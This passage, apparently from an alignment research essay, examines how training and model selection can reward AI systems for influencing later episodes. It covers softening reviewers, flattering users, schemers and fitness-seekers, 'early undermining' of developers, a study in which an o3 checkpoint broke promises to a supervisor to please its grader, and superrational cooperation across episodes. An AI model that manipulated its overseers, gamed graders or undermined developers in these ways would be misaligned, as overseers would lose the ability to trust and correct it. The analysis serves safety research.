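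They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because it starts from the cooperative state its predecessor left, but the original defector now starts from its own defection and earns −1/2. One step later, by the same table, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three remaining cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and soon all five cooperate again.

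The researchers ran a control experiment with a different outer loop to separate the two explanations. This loop used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to maximize the sum of the rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive without copying learners. With population-based training, the correlation between a learner and the state it inherits can also reveal the incentive.

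None of these learners planned anything, since a single number can't represent the next step or a reason to care about it. The outer loop selected a behavior that happened to increase reward later. A more capable model might produce the same behavior by reasoning about later episodes, and an outer loop that compares only scores couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

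A learner can also fail the game without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They set the discount rate to 0, so each estimate was the average reward the learner had received for that action. In three of five runs, the learner nevertheless kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

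The learner's moves come in long runs, so its previous move is usually the same as its current one. Most of its defections therefore follow defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The learner credits its current action with a reward that its previous action helped produce. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2, so the learner would defect.

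A rough calculation, which the paper doesn't include, shows how cooperation can persist. The learner chooses at random 10% of the time, and half of those choices happen to match its current preference, so it goes against its preference in 5% of steps. While it mostly cooperates, defection earns an average of

0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × (−1/2) = 0.45

While the learner mostly defects, defection earns an average of −0.45, so its estimate for defection rises during cooperating phases and falls during defecting phases. But it updates this estimate in only 5% of steps during cooperating phases, compared with 95% during defecting phases.

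While the learner cooperates, its estimate for defection therefore rises slowly until it overtakes the estimate for cooperation, and the learner switches to defecting. The estimate for defection then drops quickly, while the estimate for cooperation hardly changes because the learner rarely cooperates during this phase. The learner then returns to cooperating.

The two estimates balance if the learner spends about 15 steps in cooperating phases for every step in a defecting phase. The average for defection is then

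(15 × 0.45 − 19 × 0.45) / 34 ≈ −0.05

and the average for cooperation comes to about −0.05 as well. Such a learner would cooperate in about 89% of its steps.

This can be checked against the paper's appendix, where both estimates stayed around −0.07 in the runs where cooperation persisted. Equal estimates must also equal the overall average reward, which is −(1 − p)/2 for a learner that cooperates in a proportion p of its steps. An average of −0.07 therefore implies cooperation in 86% of steps, which is within the observed range. For a learner that settles into defecting, the same method predicts estimates of −0.45 for defection and −0.95 for cooperation. The appendix reports about −0.45 and −0.92.

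This failure was less common than the first five runs suggest. In a set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 learners mostly cooperated and the rest learned to defect. The researchers also had to give each learner an artificial first memory of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2, and set the initial state to cooperation. Without such a start, the learners always came to defect. Once established, however, cooperation could persist through runs of 50,000 steps.

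The economists Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) later explained a very similar effect mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They studied two Q-learning algorithms that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player starts with two dollars and can keep them or invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money, but when g was large the algorithms invested most of the time. They couldn't have been rewarding or punishing each other, because they kept no memory of earlier moves.

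The authors call the mechanism "spontaneous coupling". Each algorithm learns slowly about actions it rarely takes, so it keeps an outdated, favorable estimate of cooperation while both players defect. Both then return to cooperating at nearly the same time. In a continuous-time approximation, for players that start with equal estimates, cooperation can persist only if the rate of random choices is below

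1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Below this threshold, the initial estimates determine whether the players end up mostly cooperating or always defecting. Above it, they always end up defecting.

Apart from a change of scale, the game against one's past self has the same rewards as the investment game with g = 4/3. The threshold would then be 0.29, which is above the rate of 0.1 at which the learners in that experiment chose at random. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since it concerns two players who move at the same time and learn at a constant rate. But it fits the importance of the starting memory and the two outcomes that Krueger and colleagues observed. The formula doesn't contain the discount rate, so making such an algorithm more myopic wouldn't prevent the effect. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, updating the estimates for all actions at the same speed would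 prevent it.

Policy-gradient methods don't keep a running average for each action, so this result doesn't carry over directly to the usual training of language models. The customer-service agent that learned from its stored ratings to grant refunds is more like Q-learning. If a reviewer had become lenient for some other reason, such an agent might attribute the higher ratings to whatever it was doing at the time.

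### A simulated news service

The unit tests isolate the mechanism but don't resemble any product, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender (a small neural network) chooses an article for the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Training rewards the recommender only for predicting that click.

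The recommender's choice of top article also changes its future users. Each type of user becomes more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests it, and more loyal types arrive more often. Users also become more interested in the top article's topic. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so some shift was certain, and they tested whether an outer loop would increase it.

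They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders. Every ten steps, the outer loop of population-based training copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate, but in this experiment it didn't vary the hyperparameters. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and users' interests ended up further from where they started. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

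Faster change alone would be weak evidence, because a recommender that learns sooner also starts to affect its users sooner. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed their users less than the others did, and above 60% they changed them more. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. If that holds more widely, a test on weak models could miss the problem.

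The 60% figure applies only to this simulation, which the researchers call "an extremely crude representation of reality". The comparison averages over all trials, recommenders and time steps, which makes the cause harder to identify than in the unit tests. The general pattern held under other settings, as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests did.

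### Outer loops in current practice

Developers of language models compare and select models in several ways, whether or not they think of this as an outer loop:

| Process | What developers compare | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Learners within one run | Weights and settings, repeatedly |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Saved versions of a model from one run | Weights, usually once |
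| Tuning between runs | The results of whole training runs | Settings only |
| Deciding on a release | Finished candidate models | The whole model |

Such a process can favor influence on later episodes only if that influence affects the scores it compares. In the ten-report example, the model that softens the reviewer loses if developers compare models on a single report with a fresh reviewer, but wins if they compare ten-report totals. It would even win on the tenth report alone, by 9 to 7, because the reviewer has already read the other nine. The same correlation let population-based training favor cooperation with an interval of one step. Developers therefore can't rule out the problem by scoring only a short stretch of work if the model has already shaped the conditions of the test.

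Researchers have recently applied population-based training to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight learners on puzzles, other reasoning problems, and tasks that required software tools. They periodically tested each learner on separate validation problems. If a learner was in the bottom quarter and far enough behind the best one, it copied the weights of a stronger learner.

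Selecting among weights had a large effect on the puzzles when the initial settings were deliberately poor. Eight learners trained independently reached an average accuracy of 40.9%. Copying weights without changing any settings raised this to 70.1%, and also varying the settings raised it to 76.4%. With carefully tuned settings, the benefit was only about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues also gave new learners the settings that a population had reached by the end of its training. These learners did better than those with the original settings but worse than the population itself, so the copied weights had contributed something that the final settings alone could not.

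These experiments don't show that the outer loop selected for influence on later episodes, and it had little opportunity to do so. Solving one puzzle doesn't make the next one easier, and nothing a learner did in training could change the validation problems. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was absent rather than hidden. Developers could create one by validating their models on linked tasks, such as a month of work for the same simulated customer or a series of projects that share a memory. The population of eight was also smaller than any in the unit tests, where the effect depended on large populations. But language models may depend less on luck than those learners did, because they begin with a wide range of behavior learned from human text.

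No published study seems to have repeated the unit tests with language models. Xu and colleagues' method supplies the outer loop such an experiment would need. Researchers would have to add validation episodes that affect one another, then compare the population with learners trained independently on the same tasks.

Tuning between runs is a weaker form of selection because each new run starts without the weights of the last one. Xu and colleagues call this the usual practice, and they tuned the initial settings for their main experiments by hand over successive trial runs. A habit of influencing later episodes would survive this process only if the chosen settings tended to produce it again. AI agents can now do some of this tuning, which could allow many more rounds of comparison. But when Xu and colleagues let a language model decide what to copy and change, their preliminary results were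 fragile and sensitive to the prompt.

A release decision accepts or rejects a whole model, and it sometimes depends on what users do after a conversation ends. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers created many candidate versions, chose the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

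A conversation can affect whether the user comes back the next day. OpenAI's account of the update doesn't list this among the signals that reward individual responses, but it does say the company examines "usage patterns" when it tests candidate models on users. So even if training didn't reward responses for bringing users back, that effect could still have influenced which model OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the company by the time of this update.

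It is less clear how much this selection contributed to the flattery, because training on users' ratings had probably encouraged flattery before anyone compared the candidates. People also return to a product because it is useful, which is the reason OpenAI's spokesperson gave for tracking whether they return. The published accounts don't separate users who came back because HH had helped them from those it had flattered into coming back.

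A single release decision also provides little information. Choosing one of eight candidates provides at most three bits, whereas training adjusts a model in response to many rewards. Selection this weak is unlikely to produce a complicated strategy from nothing, but it can have a large effect if the candidates already differ in how strongly they influence their users, or if a company makes many such choices in the same direction.

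Selection can also preserve traits that nobody chose. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, which had also been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Because it was choosing between whole models, it couldn't keep those improvements without also keeping the flattery.

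OpenAI later released GPT-5, which flattered users less. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Later candidates for release therefore faced a similar test. A model that understood how its developers choose releases might try to be chosen even if no earlier selection had favored that aim.

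## Why rewarding one episode at a time does not confine an agent's reasoning to it

A model could have goals that extend to later episodes even if neither the update rule nor an outer loop ever favored such goals. Myopic training gives an action credit only for reward within a short span, such as its own episode. It does not guarantee myopic cognition, which is reasoning that ignores effects beyond that span. Developers can check that training is myopic by reading their code, but they can't check the model's reasoning that way.

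According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Behavior alone can't show whether an agent is myopic, because any sequence of actions could come from a myopic agent with some suitable goal. For example, an agent that wants only to flatter the reviewer in each report is myopic, even though its flattery makes the reviewer more lenient toward the next report.

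### From myopic training to myopic cognition

The argument that myopic training should produce myopic cognition goes roughly like this:

1. Each update credits an action only with reward from its own episode.
2. If a model gives up reward in one episode to benefit later ones, updates therefore make that behavior less likely.
3. A model that cares about later episodes will sometimes give up reward for them during training.
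4. Training is long and varied enough to remove whatever causes this behavior.
5. The finished model therefore doesn't care about later episodes.

The premises about credit are broadly true of policy-gradient training, as long as no outer loop compares whole models. The weak premise is that a model that cares about later episodes will give up reward for them during training. Updates depend on what the model did and the reward it received, not on its reasons. Training removes only dispositions that lower reward during training, so a concern for later episodes can survive if it doesn't lower that reward.

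A goal that extends to later episodes might leave a model's reward unchanged because the model never gets a chance to trade present reward for later reward, or because it has no information that other episodes exist. The goal could also raise reward if the model's reasoning favors a high score now as the best way to achieve that goal later.

Training may put little pressure on a model to stop caring about later episodes. Suppose a fraction p of training episodes offers a chance to help later episodes by giving up c points in the current one, and the model always takes it. Its average reward then falls by pc. If the model gives up 1 point to soften the reviewer, as in the ten-report example, and the chance comes up once in a thousand episodes, it loses an average of 0.001 points per episode. If the chance never comes up, the loss is zero however long training lasts.

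Even a large penalty might not remove the concern. The model could instead learn that this reviewer isn't worth softening, or that its developers check for softening. Either lesson would stop the behavior in training, but not necessarily elsewhere.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The argument is also weaker if the model doesn't want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these usually concern the task. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin has been processing trash and bins, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later discovers that a button delivers its reward, it has no particular reason to press the button. Pressing it might even change what the robot cares about, so that it stops picking up trash.

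Training that selects for reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favors seeking reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who mainly pursue it.

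Ending rewards at the episode boundary doesn't limit an agent's goal to one episode, because a goal such as "the trash is in the bin" contains no reference to episodes.

Turner's argument shows that reward needn't become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule out the possibility. He expected trained agents to value reward weakly, if at all, compared with other things. But he was writing about policy-gradient methods in general and hadn't analyzed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. He also noted that training on many different tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since such reasoning is useful in all of them. Today's leading models learn from text before reinforcement learning and are trained on many different tasks.

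### How a beyond-episode goal could arise

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. The goal may arise because it leads the model to play the training game (seek high reward in training as a means to something else), or it may arise for other reasons.

In the account he considers more common, the goal arises for other reasons. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because early in training it doesn't know about other episodes and the broader goal performs just as well. It may later gain situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and how that training works. It might then realize that it will collect the most coins if it scores well now, avoids modification and pursues coins more freely later. A goal could also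 broaden after the model becomes situationally aware. For example, a science model might gradually come to want to understand as much of the universe as it can.

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that desire doesn't expire after five minutes. His main reason for doubt is that training penalizes the desire whenever it lowers the score. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it fails the task, and training updates the model in response.

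The way models track time adds to Carlsmith's concern. He defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, but a model may count tokens, clicks or simulation steps. If an assistant learns to finish a job within 100 clicks, a user could still leave for a week between two of them. A goal limited to 100 clicks could therefore extend well past the period in which consequences affect training.

Developers can try to train such goals out by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalizing it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this is promising before the model is situationally aware. Once it is, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the trade because it recognizes the test, so developers can no longer conclude from a refusal that the goal is gone. How well the method works also depends on how many kinds of trade developers think to test and on how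 much "slack" there is, meaning how far training allows goals that get slightly less than the maximum reward.

In the other account, gradient descent produces the long-term goal because the goal raises reward. For example, a situationally aware model might be curious only about things within the current episode, and this curiosity might distract it from its task. If it became curious about the whole future, it might decide to score well now so that it could explore later, which would raise its reward. Training could therefore, in principle, extend its curiosity beyond the current episode.

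Gradient descent may have difficulty giving a model long-term goals, because it makes small changes and each one has to improve reward. A slightly longer horizon may give the model no reason to play the training game, especially if developers can still modify it within that time. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to his synapses seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future. But people once had similar intuitions about whether eyes could evolve, and a network with a huge number of parameters may offer paths that nobody would think of. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that long-term goals could develop this way.

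The training-game account requires more than the other account, which needs only a broad goal that happens to lose the agent little reward. The two can also combine. A long-term drive might arise by chance and lead the agent to play the training game, and training might then strengthen the drive because the agent scores well.

A model might also settle on a long-term goal by thinking about what it wants. For example, a model with various impulses related to coins could conclude that it wants as many coins as possible. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, since many people who reflect on their goals still choose short-term ones, but Mallen writes in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. If so, knowing how training assigns credit would reveal little about a model's eventual time horizon.

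### Longer episodes and long-term tasks

Carlsmith also tentatively concludes that longer training episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely, although the basic argument against such goals applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of one month. No training process on Earth can penalize a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and training on month-long episodes will select against a model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies.

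But a model that trains on month-long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and gets better at predicting them. If a long-term goal can guide behavior only with the help of such habits, longer episodes provide some of that help. Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model that already cares about the next year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one that cares about the next five minutes, though he says he doesn't know how to justify this.

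Developers may also use short episodes to train a model for long-term results. A company that wants a model to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward, so it might reward actions that a supervisor expects to be profitable. If this works, the developers have deliberately given the model a goal that extends beyond the episode.

The model may also acquire a goal its trainers didn't want. A supervisor might correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but fail to see that it will also do a lot of harm to people outside the company. A reward based on the actual results could be lower if that harm occurred. Carlsmith therefore thinks that relying on predictions raises the chance of instilling the wrong long-term goal. The model might instead learn simply to please the supervisor, and its horizon would then remain short.

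### Would gradient descent remove the concern?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and a correspondent debated online whether ordinary training would leave a model caring about later episodes. Hubinger thought it might, because agents that care about later episodes could be simpler or easier for training to find. The correspondent doubted this, since some of the model's parameters presumably control how far ahead it looks. If looking past the current episode hurts the model's performance in it, the correspondent argued, gradient descent will keep adjusting those parameters until the model stops doing so.

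Hubinger disagreed. He pointed out that reinforcement learning discounts reward from step to step within an episode and ignores everything after the end, so there is no discount rate between episodes. He thought that an agent acting in the real world, where its actions in one episode affect the next, would naturally generalize by valuing reward beyond the artificial boundary too, discounted as it had learned to do within an episode.

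The correspondent had in mind a different system, a program that answers single questions. Its episodes have no separate steps, so it has no discounting within an episode that could extend to later ones. To care about later episodes, it would have to learn a discount rate between episodes or a fixed horizon, and the correspondent still expected gradient descent to remove either one. The correspondent also asked why developers couldn't set the discount rate within episodes to zero as well. That might work for a program that gives one answer at a time, but if a language model is rewarded only at the end of a long task, only its last action would get credit.

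The correspondent's argument works fully only if any concern for later episodes, however slight, reduces the agent's reward. In the ten-report example, suppose the agent values each point on a later report at w points on the present one. Softening the reviewer loses 1 point now and gains 18 points later, so the agent softens only if 18w is greater than 1, or w is above about 0.056. Training that penalizes softening can push w down to that level. But an agent with w = 0.05 already writes every report honestly and earns exactly what an agent with w = 0 earns, so training does not push w any lower. If the agent later meets a reviewer it can soften by giving up only half a point, it will do so, because the same 18-point gain is worth 0.9 points to it.

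Language models choose partly at random, so a model with w = 0.05 might still soften the reviewer slightly more often than one with no concern. Some pressure would remain, but it would fade as softening became rare.

Hubinger's argument is strongest if episodes are separate in training and become connected only later. In that case w has no effect on the agent's behavior during training, so updates can't lower it. If episodes in training affect one another, and concern for later ones often reduces reward, the correspondent's argument is stronger. Hubinger also assumes that the network learns discounting as a general rule instead of a collection of habits for particular tasks, and only experiments could settle whether it does.

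Language models might also start out with some concern for other episodes. Anders (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, notes that training text often refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name. Early in reinforcement learning, a model might therefore seek reward for every instance that shares its weights, or even for models with other weights. Training a consistent persona could strengthen this tendency. Anders thinks such a goal might survive if the pressure against it is weak or absent. A model with this goal would soften the reviewer because it would count all ten grades as its own.

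### Four motives and one reviewer

If several goals lead to the same high-scoring behavior, training reward can't show which one a model has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds of motivation that could score equally well. Fitness-seekers want selection itself or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that selection would help them achieve, such as long-term power. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together produce the behavior training favors.

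Schemers are more likely to emerge because a great many long-term goals would lead a model to seek selection. Speed favors fitness-seekers, which can skip the reasoning about why selection is useful. Mallen and Shlegeris add that if a schemer only ever pursues reward in training, its unused reasoning about long-term goals might gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply wants reward.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen divides fitness-seekers further and compares them with schemers. The table applies four of his types to the first of the ten reports, assuming that each model understands its situation and doesn't coordinate with later episodes.

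| Type | What it wants | What it does in the first report | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward on the current episode | Works honestly | Honest work earns 7 and softening earns 6 |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high return for the current action | Works honestly | The single grade at the end is the return for every action |
| Deployment influence-seeker | Influence over what the AI does in deployment | Softens the reviewer if that helps it get selected | It would accept a 6 if developers choose models by ten-report totals and won't object to the flattery |
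| Schemer | Power for the sake of a long-term goal | Softens the reviewer if that serves its plan | A lenient reviewer might later approve work that a strict one would reject |

The reward-on-the-episode seeker and the return-on-the-action seeker behave differently when separate actions earn separate rewards. Suppose the reviewer grades each paragraph of a report as the agent writes it, and training credits each paragraph only with its own grade. A return-on-the-action seeker wouldn't weaken one paragraph to improve the next. Mallen thinks such a model might be less likely to take over, because doing so with one action would be nearly impossible. He puts limited trust in this, because the model might still find ways to collude across actions.

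A deployment influence-seeker would write an honest first report if it expected developers to look only at individual grades, or to discover the flattery and withdraw the model. It cares about having influence roughly while selection is happening, whereas a schemer may care about the next several decades. Mallen expects this difference to shrink if an influence-seeker gets a real chance at lasting power, because nobody could replace it once it had that power.

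He also warns that developers could produce influence-seekers by accident. A model that wants only present reward is likely to reveal its misalignment at some point, for instance by misbehaving in an honest test. If the developers respond by training until they no longer see misbehavior, they may end up with a model that has a longer horizon than the original and gives up present reward to avoid notice.

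### Small long-term motives

Mallen doesn't expect real models to fit any of these types cleanly. A model might mostly want reward on its current episode but also care slightly about the distant future. Whether that concern matters depends on how much reward the model would lose by acting on it.

Suppose a model values each point on a later report at only 0.01 points on the current one. The 18 points it could gain by softening the reviewer are then worth 0.18 points to it, so it won't give up a full point for them. But if one flattering sentence in the first report had the same effect and lowered that report's score by only 0.1 points, the model would include it. If the sentence didn't lower the score at all, any concern for later reports would be enough. Training also discourages actions like this least, because the pressure against an action depends on how much it lowers the current score.

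Mallen's example is "early undermining", meaning subversive action whose benefits come when developers deploy future models. Some opportunities for it may carry little risk of immediate discovery. If a model's main motive is immediate reward, that motive gives it little reason to pass these up, even if developers might discover the action much later.

This makes small long-term motives hard to detect. In an honest test, a model's desire for the reward on offer will probably outweigh a slight concern for the future, so the model will behave like an ordinary reward-seeker. The same model might still undermine its developers when it has almost nothing to lose by doing so. Small motives can also be good. Mallen suggests that a model with some virtuous motives might do better safety research than a pure fitness-seeker once it believes it is no longer in training.

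### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to measure whether models act on what they think a grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, so it is one kind of overseer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about their grader and observed how the models' behavior changed.

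To teach models what the grader prefers, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the preference as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no behavior to copy. Simply telling a model the preference doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test.

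A single belief would still be hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader preferred style f and the other authority preferred the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was

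gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means the model tends to agree with the grader. Averages across tasks use rates converted to log-odds, so that changes still show up in styles that were already very common or very rare.

They used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. The four authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 models for each version they tested. They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

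Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities widened in the grader's favor from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and less certain on some of the longer tasks.

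Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
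|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second. For the late checkpoint, they were nearly 70 times as high. The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before it had read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused most of the change. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

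The method also passed some checks on models whose tendencies the researchers knew in advance. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to its weak training. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For one of the coding styles, that version's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

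These results suggest that the late o3 checkpoint often acted on its beliefs about reward, more than one would expect from Turner's argument. They don't show that reward was its main goal in general. They come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check.

The study also doesn't establish the time horizon of the model's goals. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would follow the grader on a single task, but a schemer might do the same to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so a larger gap doesn't show whether a model wants this grade or what good grades will bring later. The increase during training does suggest that the model paid more attention to how its overseers judged it, but a model would need to know that whether it was playing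 the training game or pursuing a single grade.

Researchers could adapt the method to test directly whether a model cares about reward beyond the current episode. They could train one copy of the model to believe that its grader remembers flattery and will be lenient in later episodes, and another copy to believe that each episode has a new grader with no memory. If flattery lowered the current grade and only the first copy still flattered, concern for later episodes would be a plausible explanation. But a model that wants only the current episode's reward might do the same if it expected that it had made a similar sacrifice in earlier episodes for the benefit of this one.

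## Coordination between episodes that cannot communicate

An agent that wants reward only in its current episode may still have a reason to give up some of that reward to benefit later episodes, if it expects that it did the same in earlier ones. It can form this expectation without any communication between episodes, by reasoning that the same model faced the same choice earlier and probably chose as it is choosing now. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. The evidence so far suggests that common training methods discourage models from reasoning this way.

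### The button game

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe a simple case in *Open Problems with Myopia*. In each episode, an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing adds 1 to the reward of the current episode and takes 10 from the next one. The agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and on the choice in the previous episode:

| | Presses now | Refrains now |
|---|---|---|
| Previous episode pressed | −9 | −10 |
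| Previous episode refrained | 1 | 0 |

If every episode presses, each one after the first gets −9, and if every episode refrains, each gets 0. But in both rows of the table, pressing earns 1 more than refraining. Krueger and colleagues had learners play a similar game against their own past moves, with a smaller penalty for the next episode.

Xu and Hubinger would like agents to press reliably. They treat refraining as a stand-in for deception, since both give up reward now for more reward later. A myopic agent seems certain to press, because it doesn't care about the next episode and can't change what happened in the previous one. Superrationality leads it to refrain anyway:

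1. The agent wants as much reward as possible in the current episode and nothing else.
2. Another episode probably came before this one, and the choice there determined whether the agent now loses 10.
3. The agent in that episode had the same goal, faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way.
4. It therefore probably chose whatever the agent chooses now.
5. If the agent refrains, it should expect that its predecessor refrained too, which means a reward of 0. If it presses, it should expect −9.
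6. A rational agent takes the action that leads it to expect the higher reward, so it refrains.

(At one point the post has such agents "press" the button, but its argument requires them to refrain.)

The agent doesn't care about its successor at any step. It gives up 1 point, which spares its successor a loss of 10, and it benefits from its predecessor. This differs from ordinary reciprocity, in which someone helps today to receive help tomorrow, because the successor can't affect the agent's reward.

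Programs that can read each other's source code have a firmer basis for cooperating. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, and a defector can't exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true facts about the programs. Episodes of a language model can't inspect each other like this, so Step 4 is a guess based on similarity, and an agent that refrains still loses 10 if the guess is wrong.

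### Causal and evidential decision theory

The first five steps are compatible with causal decision theory (CDT), but the sixth is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT evaluates an option by how the probabilities of outcomes causally depend on it, and ignores merely evidential dependence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts evidential dependence, so it recommends the action whose choice would be the best news about the outcome.

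Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, writes the two quantities that an agent could maximize as

EDT: E[R | a]

CDT: E[R | do(a)]

where R is the reward and a is an action. The first is the reward to expect after learning that the agent did a. In the second, do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action to a, so the action reveals nothing about what came before it.

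In the button game, let q be the probability that the previous episode pressed. A CDT agent treats q as unaffected by its own choice, so it expects a reward of 1 − 10q from pressing and −10q from refraining. Pressing is better by 1 for every value of q, so the agent will press even if it is certain that its predecessor chose just as it does. It then expects a reward of −9, but regards the 10 points as lost before it chose.

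The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million. CDT recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what the boxes contain and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Defenders of EDT point out that its followers end up richer, and defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards a kind of irrationality.

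MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the underlying question as how an agent's own decisions should affect its beliefs about outcomes. If an action makes the agent see itself as a certain type, it may also change how the agent sees similar agents, which in the button game are earlier episodes of the same model.

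### How similar the episodes have to be

An EDT agent doesn't need its predecessor to be a perfect copy. Let r be the probability that the predecessor refrained if the agent refrains, and s the probability that it refrained if the agent presses. Refraining is then worth −10(1 − r) and pressing is worth 1 − 10(1 − s), so refraining is better when

r − s > 0.1

The agent's choice therefore has to shift its estimate of what its predecessor did by only ten percentage points.

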